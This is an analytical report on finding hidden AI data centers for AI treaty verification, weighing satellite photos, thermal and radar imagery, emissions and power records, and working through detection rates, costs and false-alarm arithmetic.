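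The standard data center of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, causes the opposite problem. It can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so searchers who relied on external cooling would miss it, even though Amazon was not trying to hide anything. Epoch AI's model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. That may well be right for companies that keep buying the newest hardware, but a government hiding older chips would not face that constraint.

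### Looking for the heat itself

In principle, thermal infrared imagery should avoid the need to recognize equipment. Warmer surfaces give off more infrared radiation, so a sensor that measures it can map surface temperature. Such a sensor can work at night and could distinguish a running data center from an empty shell.

Most of a data center's heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, which this kind of thermal sensor misses because it measures the temperature of the roof and the ground. A roof 2°C warmer than its neighbors radiates only about 12 extra watts per square meter, while a dense data center has to shed 5,000. The warm air also mixes quickly with the air around it. In the Phoenix measurements, Arizona State University reported that sites of 36 to 169 megawatts warmed the air downwind by an average of 0.7 to 0.9°C, and that the effect faded out within about 500 meters.

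Resolution limits the method further. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), which describes a dataset for studying city heat, gives the thermal resolution of the US government's Landsat 8 and 9 satellites as 100 meters. Each satellite returns to the same place every 16 days, so the pair provides an image every eight. A 2,000-square-meter building fills a fifth of one Landsat pixel, so the pixel averages the building's temperature with that of its surroundings. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has thermal pixels as small as 3.5 meters, so about 160 would fit on the same roof. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that HotSat-2 can take images by day and night.

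Landsat is free and has decades of archived images, so outsiders have been able to test it. A poster by Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway for the NASA-supported research team HAQAST (2025) shows a data center in Atlanta as visibly warmer than its surroundings, but gives no temperatures and does not separate waste heat from the effect of sunshine on a big roof. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, compared Landsat thermal images of two nuclear buildings in North Korea with one of an old bombing range near San Diego, a walled triangle of sand. The range looked much like the nuclear buildings and also had a hot center, which Pabian attributes to the way software had smoothed the pixels. He recommends taking thermal images at night because sunshine can be very misleading.

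The most careful test comes from Uruguay. The journalism project Amenaza Roboto, in an investigation on the website of the Pulitzer Center, studied a 12-megawatt data center that the state telephone company runs in the town of Pando. The journalists used 32,861 Landsat temperature readings from 25 years, compared the years before construction with the years of operation, and used two nearby warehouses as controls. The site had become 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings:

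- About 0.2°C was a background trend.
- About 1.6°C came from replacing vegetation with a building and pavement.
- 0.32°C came from running the servers and their cooling.

Waste heat was therefore detectable at a site close to the 10-megawatt size that matters for a search. But the roof and the parking lot had five times as much effect on the temperature as the computers did, so a program that looked for warm spots in Landsat images would mostly find buildings. The journalists could isolate the 0.32°C because they knew where the data center was and when it had opened. The site was running below capacity, with one of its four server rooms empty, and Landsat passed over at 10:30 in the morning. A full site at night might stand out better. The comparison covered only one data center and two warehouses, so it is hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere.

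In a March 2026 study, Marinoni and colleagues reported a larger effect, an average warming of 2°C around data centers. According to the Pulitzer Center, critics objected that the study had not separated waste heat from the effect of construction, and that its pixels were a kilometer wide. The data center industry's Uptime Institute also considers waste heat a minimal contributor to local warming currently.

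Sharper thermal images may do much better, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell them. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-meter image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, taken before HotSat-2 was in orbit. The company claims that heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active. This is plausible because the sensor can pick out individual hot machines at that resolution. However, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reported that SatVu did not disclose which facility the image showed, so outsiders could not easily compare it with power records. No independent group appears to have published a test of 3.5-meter thermal images on data centers with known power use.

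Drones provide even sharper thermal images. The energy data company SynMax used one at a site with several 52-megawatt units and concluded that two were running, while two others were complete but idle. Epoch AI also sometimes uses drone thermal images to find out when a data center has started up and what cooling equipment it has. But a drone has to fly over or near the site, and a government hiding a data center can refuse permission. Drone thermal imaging therefore seems more useful for confirmation than for screening.

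### Radar and exhaust fumes

Clouds block both photographs and thermal images. A radar satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and in any weather. Radar images show the shape and roughness of surfaces, and metal structures such as pylons and steel frames tend to show up brightly. Analysts can compare images from different dates to detect digging and new buildings in regions that are cloudy for months. Teague and colleagues conclude that, for underwater data centers, radar and photographs are most useful during construction and maintenance.

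Radar contributes little once a site is finished. It does not measure heat or penetrate a metal roof, and SatVu, which sells thermal imagery, points out that a radar image shows a turbine's structure but not whether it is running. The Federation of American Scientists leaves both thermal and radar imagery of data centers to future research, so nobody has established how well radar can distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

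Some data centers have their own power plants, whose exhaust is another possible sign. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured pollution from the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2, a second, larger data center from Musk's company. Its computers could draw nearly a gigawatt by July 2026. The turbines stand about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. A NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide hourly over North America first detected the plume in December 2025. After February 2026, the turbines emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour.

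That was about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour expected under the site's permit, mainly because most of the turbines lacked the required pollution controls. Gauld and colleagues calculate that their method would have detected nothing at the permitted level, so the site was visible because of its dirty exhaust as much as its size. Turbines without the controls emitted 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would emit only about 9 kilograms an hour, far too little to detect. The method also depended on images from before the turbines arrived, which the researchers subtracted to remove the pollution from Memphis.

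### How the signature fades with size

Most of the published examples are very large. The Federation of American Scientists considers mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and a single building at Omaha uses several times the power of a 10,000-chip site. Koopmanschap and Barten traced what happens to the cooling equipment as a site shrinks, assuming that nobody tries to hide it:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
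| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | cooling towers on 43% of the largest buildings, 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% |
| 100 | 100 kW | two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | packaged air conditioning on 43% |

At 10,000 H100-equivalents, they argue, the site stands out because it has the cooling of a very large building and the footprint of a small one. The figures in the first row come from EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024), a report on a 2018 survey by the US government's energy statistics agency. "Largest" means above 200,000 square feet, or about 18,600 square meters. (The agency kept the answers about cooling towers out of its public data file because people could have used such a visible feature to identify individual buildings.)

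At 1,000, the site needs only air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Engineers measure chiller capacity in tons, and a megawatt of heat is about 280 tons. One chiller typically handles a few hundred tons, so the visible cooling equipment may be one long box and a spare. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter shipping container with the same kind of air conditioning as a shop or small office, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing on the outside is distinctive.

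The general pattern is convincing, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they appear. About 3% of US commercial buildings have cooling towers and about 3% have central chillers, so by that measure chillers are no more common than towers. The United States has roughly six million commercial buildings, so around 180,000 have a cooling tower. The survey's smaller category also includes buildings nine times the size of a 2,000-square-meter data center, and the survey counts a single small rooftop tower the same as a large array. A large site may also have no towers. The buildings at Abilene, at 147 megawatts each, use air-cooled chillers.

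A better clue is the amount of cooling relative to the size of the building. An office may need around 100 watts of cooling per square meter, so 10 megawatts would suit an office of 100,000 square meters but is about 50 times what one of 2,000 would need. The ratio is nearly as extreme for a small standalone data center. But a smaller data center can more easily occupy a few rooms of a hospital, university or office block, where its cooling is hard to distinguish from the rest of the building's. Many small clusters are in such places for ordinary reasons.

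The size at which detection starts to fail is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they acknowledge that this estimate rests on one test of an automated classifier on satellite images, and that better methods or intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. It seems safest to treat 10 megawatts as the size at which openly operated sites start to blend in, though some larger ones, such as Amazon's, also blend in.

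### What no image shows

Even a perfect estimate of a site's power leaves its computing capacity uncertain, because satellites cannot see the chips. Omaha is a good example. Epoch AI lists the same 79 megawatts of IT power for each of the three finished buildings, but its estimates of their computing capacity differ greatly:

| Building | Opened | IT power | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
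| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |

The third building has almost three times the capacity of the first because Epoch AI assumes that Google filled it with newer chips. Epoch AI projects about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the same power for a fifth building, planned for 2028. The uncertainty from the type of chip can therefore be much larger than the factor of 1.4 in the power estimate.

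Epoch AI guesses the type of chip from the owner's known chip purchases and the date the building opened. This works reasonably well for Google, but searchers who find an undeclared facility will not know who owns it, and they may not know whether its chips are the latest or several years old. An operator can also replace the chips without changing anything outside.

A site's power also doesn't show what its chips are doing. An ordinary image doesn't show fan speed, and a thermal image may show that a building is busy without showing whether it is training a new AI model, answering users' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Bitcoin mines are particularly hard to tell apart from AI data centers because they also combine large electrical supplies with heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 Bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity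 of more than 10,000 megawatts and some sites as large as 500 megawatts. Bitcoin miners can usually tolerate stopping during a power cut, so a lack of backup generators is a hint that a site is a mine, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup power than they would need to keep running at full load.

The company that uses a data center may not be the one that owns it. AI developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a site it has described in detail. Even for Omaha, where Google owns the chips, its catalog lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks the entry "speculative".

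## Searching a whole country for candidates

Analysts can often tell from a sharp image whether a building at a known address is a data center. A treaty search would start without addresses, so the searchers would have to narrow millions of square kilometers down to a list of sites short enough to check. No public record shows that anyone has done this for data centers across a whole country, but parts of the method exist, and researchers have tried some of them on other kinds of sites.

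### From a map to a ranked list

Sharp images cost money and take time to examine, so searchers would start with free, blurry ones and buy sharp ones only for places they hadn't ruled out. Every step would also rule out some real data centers by mistake.

| Step | What the searchers use | What they set aside | Data centers they lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choose the land | maps of power lines, roads and towns | deserts, high mountains, land far from the grid | sites with their own power plant |
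| 2. Find new construction or large roofs | free images with 10-meter pixels | unchanged land, small buildings | sites in older or shared buildings |
| 3. Look closely | images with 30- to 50-centimeter pixels | warehouses, shops, most factories | sites with indoor cooling |
| 4. Score and rank | a classifier, analysts, other records | everything below a cutoff | sites that resemble ordinary industry |

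In the first step, a treaty search should probably discard very little land, because a government hiding a data center could build it away from the areas where commercial ones cluster. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) mapped 403 very large US sites and found 142 in Virginia. Four states accounted for more than half of the electricity the sites used.

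For the second step, searchers can take the clearest image from a 30-day window and compare it with one from the same season a year earlier. A field that turns into a building site loses its vegetation. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Milan Janosov tried this on known sites with free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Nineteen sites showed a detectable break when construction began, and 14 showed a substantial loss on a vegetation index. But Janosov already knew where the data centers were. In a nationwide search, the same test would also flag new schools and housing estates, and it would show little at a site built on sand or an old parking lot.

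Khazna's data center in Ajman is an example of how little the blurry images show. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024, the day before the developer announced that work had begun. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a road. Sharp images from May, before any official announcement had confirmed the location, had shown two fenced yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing to suggest a data center.

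Searchers who also want to catch older buildings have to keep every large roof, not just new ones. A 10,000-chip site fills only about 20 Sentinel-2 pixels. Many supermarkets are bigger than that, so a minimum size low enough to include the data center would include those supermarkets too.

The third step, which relies on the outdoor cooling equipment, generators and substation, is difficult even for ordinary industry. In *Tracking the industrial growth of modern China with high-resolution panchromatic imagery* (Brewer, Lv and Runfola, 2023), researchers collected 2,078 images of 419 known factories, power stations and ports, mostly in black and white with pixels of about 50 centimeters. They often could not distinguish industrial buildings from shops and housing, so they marked every structure. Only 30% of their software's building outlines matched a real structure under a lenient rule for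 overlap, and 11% under a stricter one. Newer software should outline buildings better, but the difficulty in telling building types apart came from the images.

In the last step, searchers combine what they know about each place into a score. Electricity records would be especially useful because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a data center that looks like an ordinary building may still draw the same high load day and night, which few businesses do. A building's appearance and its electricity use are independent evidence, so a place that stands out on both should rank higher than it would on either alone. But the records belong to the utilities, and a foreign searcher would need their cooperation.

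### A classifier that missed the small sites

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies satellite images as data centers or other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every test facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Those four drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and the smallest was a university cluster. This test is the main evidence that satellites can find sites of 10,000 chips.

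The classifier's perfect score on large sites is weak evidence that it works. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites were in the test, how Clymer selected the images, or how many ordinary buildings the classifier flagged by mistake. The number of mistaken flags matters because a program that flagged every large flat roof would also get a perfect score on large sites.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the sample size. If a classifier detects a share *s* of small sites, the chance that it misses four in a row is:

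(1 − s)⁴

A classifier with a sensitivity of 50% would have a one in 16 chance, or about 6%, of missing all four data centers. Statisticians commonly treat a result as surprising when its chance is below 5%, which would require a sensitivity of at least 53% here. So a classifier that finds half of all small data centers could still have missed these four.

The same reasoning applies to the large sites, where the chance of finding all *n* of them is *s* to the power *n*:

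| Large sites tested, all found | Lowest sensitivity that would not be surprising |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

Even these figures apply only if the test sites resemble the undeclared sites a search is meant to find. Known data centers are probably easier to detect than undeclared ones, as archaeologists found with known burial mounds.

The classifier's detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, and the test sample contained no sites between that and 10. There may also be no sharp limit, with detection becoming gradually less reliable as sites get smaller.

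### Epoch AI starts with the news

Epoch AI's catalog, the best-documented public search for AI data centers, makes little use of images to find them. It covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, mostly in the United States. According to its methodology, the leads come from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media and Epoch's own earlier list of AI clusters. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and the data company Aterio reported one called Goodnight. The analysts then use images and permits to work out what is at each site.

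Epoch AI reverses the order used in archaeology by learning about a site on the ground first and then checking it from above. Its success is therefore good evidence of how well images confirm a lead, but weak evidence of how well they would find one.

Two of its finds come closer to a real search. After reading that some of Amazon's sites were in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts scanned the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and zoomed in on the buildings. These matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. In the second case, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta building in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

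The analysts had a lot of help with both finds. In Mississippi they knew the county, the owner and what the owner's buildings look like. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometers, and China is about 5,000 times as large. When images aren't enough, Epoch AI searches for text and often finds a more precise address in a permit. Analysts looking for undeclared sites in a closed country would have few such documents.

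Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It compared the capacity of its sites with the total from its database of chip sales. Such a total lets searchers estimate how much capacity is missing from a catalog without having found the missing sites.

The figure has risen quickly. It was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. More work finds more sites, at least while most owners are not hiding them.

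But the 46% coverage figure does not measure the sensitivity of a search. Epoch AI mostly works down from the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity was left out deliberately. The figure is also a share of capacity, not of the number of sites, so a hidden 10-megawatt site would barely change it. The average site in the catalog has about 157 megawatts of IT power, and the five largest make up a quarter of the total. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

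A second inventory, by Guidi and colleagues, is also incomplete. They began with 675 very large US data centers listed by a commercial provider and checked them by hand and against satellite images and maps. They could obtain complete data for only 403, even though the United States has public permits, a busy trade press and companies that sell lists of data centers. Those 403 account for an estimated 56% to 82% of the electricity that very large data centers use in the country.

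### The dispute over finding sites from scratch

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for following a known site but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch," because recent sharp images are harder to get than old ones and a finished data center changes too little to attract attention. It also describes automated detection as mostly conceptual, because a detector would need many training images and a way to rule out other industrial buildings. The author has experience with this work, having previously annotated images for Epoch AI's catalog.

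Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI infrastructure, were more skeptical in late 2024. The Federation of American Scientists summarizes their view as being that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because they do not readily show the number of chips, the type of chip or the electricity use. This objection is largely about measuring what is inside a building, so it could be correct even if satellites found every data center.

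Proposals for verifying treaties are more optimistic. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) rate detecting data center construction by satellite as highly feasible, and think it could be ready in less than a year. They give thermal imagery the same rating, since a building full of chips that are constantly running and being cooled may stay in a narrow temperature range all day. Baker and colleagues say that images could help find hidden data centers, especially if inspectors can visit suspect sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centers are discoverable because their chillers are hard to hide.

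Scher and Thiergart disagree less with the Federation of American Scientists than their conclusions suggest. Both expect satellites to show large construction projects, and both doubt that the images alone will identify the building. Scher and Thiergart say in a note that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and may struggle to separate them from other industrial buildings. The two sources differ mainly on whether detecting a large construction project is very useful without identifying the building.

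The federation's first reason, the difficulty of getting recent images, applies mostly to outsiders, since a government with its own satellites would not have much trouble getting them. But the buildings look plain, which is a problem for anyone searching.

### What machines have already mapped

Software has searched the whole world for other kinds of infrastructure. *Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) trained two models, one for solar plants and one for wind turbines, on locations that volunteers had marked on OpenStreetMap. It then ran the models over nearly 14 trillion pixels of satellite imagery, each 4.7 meters wide at the equator, and mapped 86,410 solar installations and 375,197 turbines. Computing costs were between $281 and $2,014.

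Their method also has two stages. The first model flags generously, and a second model removes false alarms from its list. Before that, Robinson and colleagues dropped training examples that appeared to be mislabelled. They also ran early versions over new regions, picked out the false alarms by eye and put them back into the training set as counterexamples. On test sets, the cleanup had these effects:

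| Target | Precision before | Precision after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind turbines | 60% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Solar installations | 7% | 51% | 23% | 20% |

The turbine results are impressive, but the solar results are much less so. Half of the solar detections were wrong, and the model missed four out of five installations. It still found 80% of the total solar area, presumably because it caught most of the big solar farms and missed many small ones. Mismatched outlines may explain part of the gap between the count and area figures.

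The map works well for its intended purpose. Robinson and colleagues' estimates of each country's solar capacity correlated closely with figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (r² = 0.96). Their global total was still 574.5 gigawatts too low, probably in part because they only looked for installations larger than 10,000 square meters. Someone studying the growth of solar power can correct for a consistent undercount, but that correction wouldn't show a treaty inspector where a missing site is.

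These inventories show that the sheer size of a country is no longer much of an obstacle. They are weaker evidence that software could pick out data centers, for three reasons:

- **Appearance.** A wind turbine looks much the same in Iowa and Inner Mongolia, and solar panels face the sky. The machinery that gives a data center away varies with the owner, the climate and the age of the site.
- **Examples.** The solar model began with 18,502 training samples and the turbine model with more than 270,000 marked turbines. Epoch AI catalogs 96 AI data centers.
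- **Detail.** At 4.7 meters per pixel, a large cooling-tower fan fills about one pixel, and the fans on a chiller disappear.

Sharper images would solve the last problem, but they would be expensive. Going from 4.7-meter to 50-centimeter resolution means about 88 times as many pixels. At the same cost per pixel, the computing for a worldwide search would still be very cheap, at $25,000 to $180,000.

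Another approach is to look for what a site emits. *A Geospatial Approach to Measuring Economic Activity* (Yang, Ai and Arkolakis, 2025) describes a neural network trained to locate Chinese steel plants from air pollution, night lights and surface temperature. The data came from about 1.4 million grid cells, each one kilometer wide. The paper describes the grid as covering all of China, but that many cells would cover only about 15% of the country. The network located about 40% of the plants that were not in its training data to within one kilometer, and 70% to within five.

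Fine particles in the air were among the most useful clues for finding steel plants. Steelmaking is one of the dirtiest industries, yet the method still failed to locate most plants to within a kilometer. A data center on grid power emits little besides warm air, so the same method would probably do worse.

### The price of a complete set of images

The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China has an area of about 9.6 million square kilometers, so one complete pass at the lowest price would cost:

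9,600,000 × $15 = $144 million

The table compares this with a price of $300, and with buying images only for the 1% of the country that earlier steps had not ruled out.

| Images bought | At $15 per km² | At $300 per km² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole country, once | $144 million | $2.9 billion |
| Whole country, four times a year | $576 million | $11.5 billion |
| 1% of the country, once | $1.4 million | $29 million |

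The lower price may well be too optimistic. Price depends on resolution, and images sharp enough to count chiller fans are unlikely to be the cheapest. New images may also cost more than archived ones.

A major government could afford the cheapest complete pass, but a university or small research group could not. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $380 million for a 10-megawatt site, the size the search was meant to find. One pass over China at the lowest price would cost less than half that.

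Analysts' time could be a bigger constraint than the price. An analyst who spent one minute on each square kilometer of China would need 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work. Software would have to do the initial screening, and the analysts' workload would depend on how many false alarms it produced.

Rough leads from other sensors can also save money. If a method like the one for steel plants located a site to within five kilometers, searchers would have to examine a circle of about 79 square kilometers. At the lowest price, sharp images of that area would cost around $1,200.

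### Clouds, revisits and building time

Clouds can hide sites even when someone pays for a complete pass over a country. Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, or six times a month. If clouds cover a site on 70% of passes, and passes are independent, the chance of getting no clear image in a month is 0.7⁶, or 12%. If clouds cover it on 90% of passes, the chance is 53%. The real chances are higher because cloudy days tend to come in runs. The Federation of American Scientists regards weather as a significant barrier in very cloudy or rainy regions.

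Searchers should count a place that stayed under cloud as unsearched rather than empty, or they will overstate their coverage in the regions where it was poorest. Archaeologists in the Amazon did the same with areas where too few laser points had reached the ground.

Clear, high-resolution images are less frequent. Brewer and colleagues found that many places in China appeared in them at least once a year on average over the previous 15 years, and some as often as daily. The places imaged daily were presumably already of interest to someone.

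Yearly images are infrequent compared with the speed of construction. A data center takes 18 to 30 months, but part of that is planning, when there is nothing to photograph. At Ajman, the roof was well advanced 13 months after the image that showed the outline of the site. Someone with one sharp image a year would have had one or two chances to see the site under construction, and could have missed the months when the floor was open.

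Free images fill some of this gap because they are taken often enough to show when a field became a building site. They are also archived, so searchers who become suspicious of a building in 2026 can check when it was built. However, the sharp images that would have shown its interior during construction may never have been taken.

Comparing old and new images doesn't help much if there was no construction. Teague and colleagues note that concealing a data center as an ordinary industrial building requires very little visible building work, and that the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments. To find a site like that, searchers would have to examine every large building in the country.

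## False alarms, misses and what an empty search proves

A search that examines every large building in a country will flag many ordinary ones and may still miss a hidden data center. With simple arithmetic, a government can use the rates of these errors to help estimate how likely a flagged site is to be a hidden data center and how reassured it should be if the search finds nothing.

### Why most candidates are false

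Take N places, of which a share b are undeclared facilities. If screening has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, it flags N × b × s of the facilities and N × (1 − b) × f of the other places. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The following example is illustrative. A country has 200,000 large buildings, roughly the number of US commercial buildings with a cooling tower, and five of them are undeclared facilities. The first filter, a satellite image classifier, has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The second uses a different kind of remote evidence, such as electricity records, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The two filters make their errors independently. (Fractions of a facility are averages over many such searches.)

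| | Undeclared facilities | Other buildings | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the search | 5 | 199,995 | 0.0025% |
| After the first filter | 4.5 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second filter | 4.05 | 40 | 9% |

Working in odds gives the same result with less arithmetic. Before the search, the odds that a given building is a hidden facility are 1 to 40,000. Passing a filter multiplies the odds by s / f, which is 90 for the first filter and 45 for the second. After a building passes both, the odds are about 1 to 10.

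The ratio s / f also shows where there is room for improvement. Raising the first filter's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would improve the odds by only a ninth, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would improve them tenfold. Someone who wants a short list of candidates should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms, though this won't help find the facilities the filters miss.

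### What a second stage cannot fix

The first filter keeps 90% of the hidden facilities and the second keeps 90% of those, which leaves 81%. Adding the second filter cuts the false alarms from 2,000 to 40 but raises the expected share of facilities missed from 10% to 19%. Inspectors could rule out the remaining false alarms by visiting all 44 candidates, but they would still miss the one facility, on average, that the filters had rejected. Because later checks can't recover a rejected site, the first filter has to flag doubtful sites too if missing a facility would be serious.

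Multiplying the rates is valid only if the filters fail for unrelated reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent. That is reasonable for many buildings, but a Bitcoin mine has heavy cooling and a steady load, so it would probably set off both filters. The table shows how much the independence assumption matters in the example. "Shared errors" means that the two filters are wrong about the same buildings as often as their error rates allow.

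| Rule for flagging a building | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both filters must flag it | finds 81%, 40 false alarms | finds 90%, 2,000 false alarms |
| Either filter may flag it | finds 99%, 6,000 false alarms | finds 90%, 4,000 false alarms |

If a site is flagged only when both filters flag it, missing the same facilities does no extra harm, since the first filter has already lost them. But a second filter that wrongly flags the same sites as the first is useless, because it removes no false alarms. If a flag from either filter is enough, missing the same facilities is the problem, because the second filter adds nothing to the 90% that the first one finds.

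Several search methods that each find 90% of ordinary data centers might all miss the same underwater one. Baker and colleagues expect inspections and related methods to struggle with sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and Teague and colleagues write that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater sites are.

### How a limit on visits sets the cutoff

Most classifiers give each building a score, and the searchers choose the cutoff above which a building becomes a candidate. If a treaty limits the number of inspections a year, that limit largely determines the cutoff.

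Suppose the scores of ordinary buildings follow a bell curve, and those of hidden facilities follow the same curve shifted upward. A shift of about 3.6 standard deviations reproduces the first filter's 90% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate. Raising the cutoff then has these effects:

| False alarms on the list | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Hidden facilities on the list, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
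| 2,000 | 1% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 70% | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.02% | 53% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.01% | 46% | 2.3 |

With one filter, getting down to 40 false alarms means missing almost half of the facilities. The two-filter search also had 40 false alarms, but it found 81%. A second kind of evidence is therefore worth much more than a stricter cutoff on the first, provided that its errors really are independent. (Real scores seldom follow neat bell curves, particularly at the extremes, so the exact percentages matter less than the comparison.)

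If the treaty allowed 20 visits a year, inspectors could check 45% of the 44 candidates in the first year. Any given hidden facility would have a 37% chance of a visit that year (0.81 × 0.45). Checking the whole list would take more than two years, while a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about a day.

The chance of finding at least one of the five facilities in the first year is much higher, about 90%. One is enough to prove a violation, so a government with several hidden sites runs a greater risk of being caught than the 37% chance for a single site. But the 90% figure again assumes that the chances of finding each site are independent. If the same engineers hid all five sites in the same way, the filters might miss all five for the same reason.

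### How many look-alikes there are

The example treats all 199,995 other buildings as equally likely to cause a false alarm. In practice, most false alarms would come from a much smaller group of buildings that also use a lot of power and cooling.

The obvious false alarms are data centers without undeclared AI chips. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. They first estimated that 110 to 225 sites were above 100 megawatts, by adding up the sites that big technology companies reported and comparing the result with the industry's total power use. From that they derived an estimate of 225 to 1,100 sites between 10 and 100 megawatts. These ranges are 70% confidence intervals, and Pilz and Heim expected the published data to leave out many company-owned sites and sites in China.

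The true number is probably higher now. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, the largest cloud and internet companies had 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025 and almost 800 more planned. That count is based on the type of company, not on power, but most of the 1,360 probably exceed 10 megawatts, because the 403 US sites that Guidi and colleagues mapped, which belong to roughly the same class, averaged 39.9 megawatts of capacity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 megawatts that developers have announced since early 2021, though some may never be built.

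An agreement could keep most of these sites from causing false alarms by requiring owners to register every large data center, including those without AI chips. Searchers could then cross the registered addresses off their list.

Cryptocurrency mines would be harder to rule out. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 US mines, identified from trade publications, company reports, news articles and letters that mining companies had sent to members of Congress. The agency had power figures for only 101 of them, and both a location and a power figure for only 52. An independent estimate, based on worldwide Bitcoin mining, put US consumption at 25 to 91 terawatt-hours a year. The listed mines would use about 70, so the list could be nearly complete or could be missing mines that account for about a quarter of US consumption.

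The agency planned a mandatory survey for 2024 but discontinued it. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better counting of the mines as an option for the federal government. The United States therefore lacked a full list of these conspicuous look-alikes even on its own territory, where it can compel companies to answer. Mining companies also move their machines in containers to wherever electricity is cheap, so a list goes out of date.

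Koopmanschap and Barten name other customers that draw steady power day and night, but do not count most of them:

| Steady load | Data centers worldwide above this size | Other customers with a similar load |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 (2023 estimate) | Bitcoin mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | fewer than 30,000 | hospitals, hotels, large supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
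| 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions |

Suppose electricity records let searchers narrow the 200,000 buildings to 2,000 customers (a guess) with a steady load above 10 megawatts, including all five hidden facilities. The base rate would rise from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 400. If the satellite classifier still had a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag 20 ordinary sites and 4.5 hidden ones, a precision of 18%.

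The screening method would almost certainly do worse, because the easy cases, such as warehouses and supermarkets, would already have been removed. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the remaining smelters, mines and chemical plants, the list would have 400 false alarms and a precision of about 1%. Searchers would need to measure the false-alarm rate on these look-alikes, because a rate from one population can't simply be applied to another.

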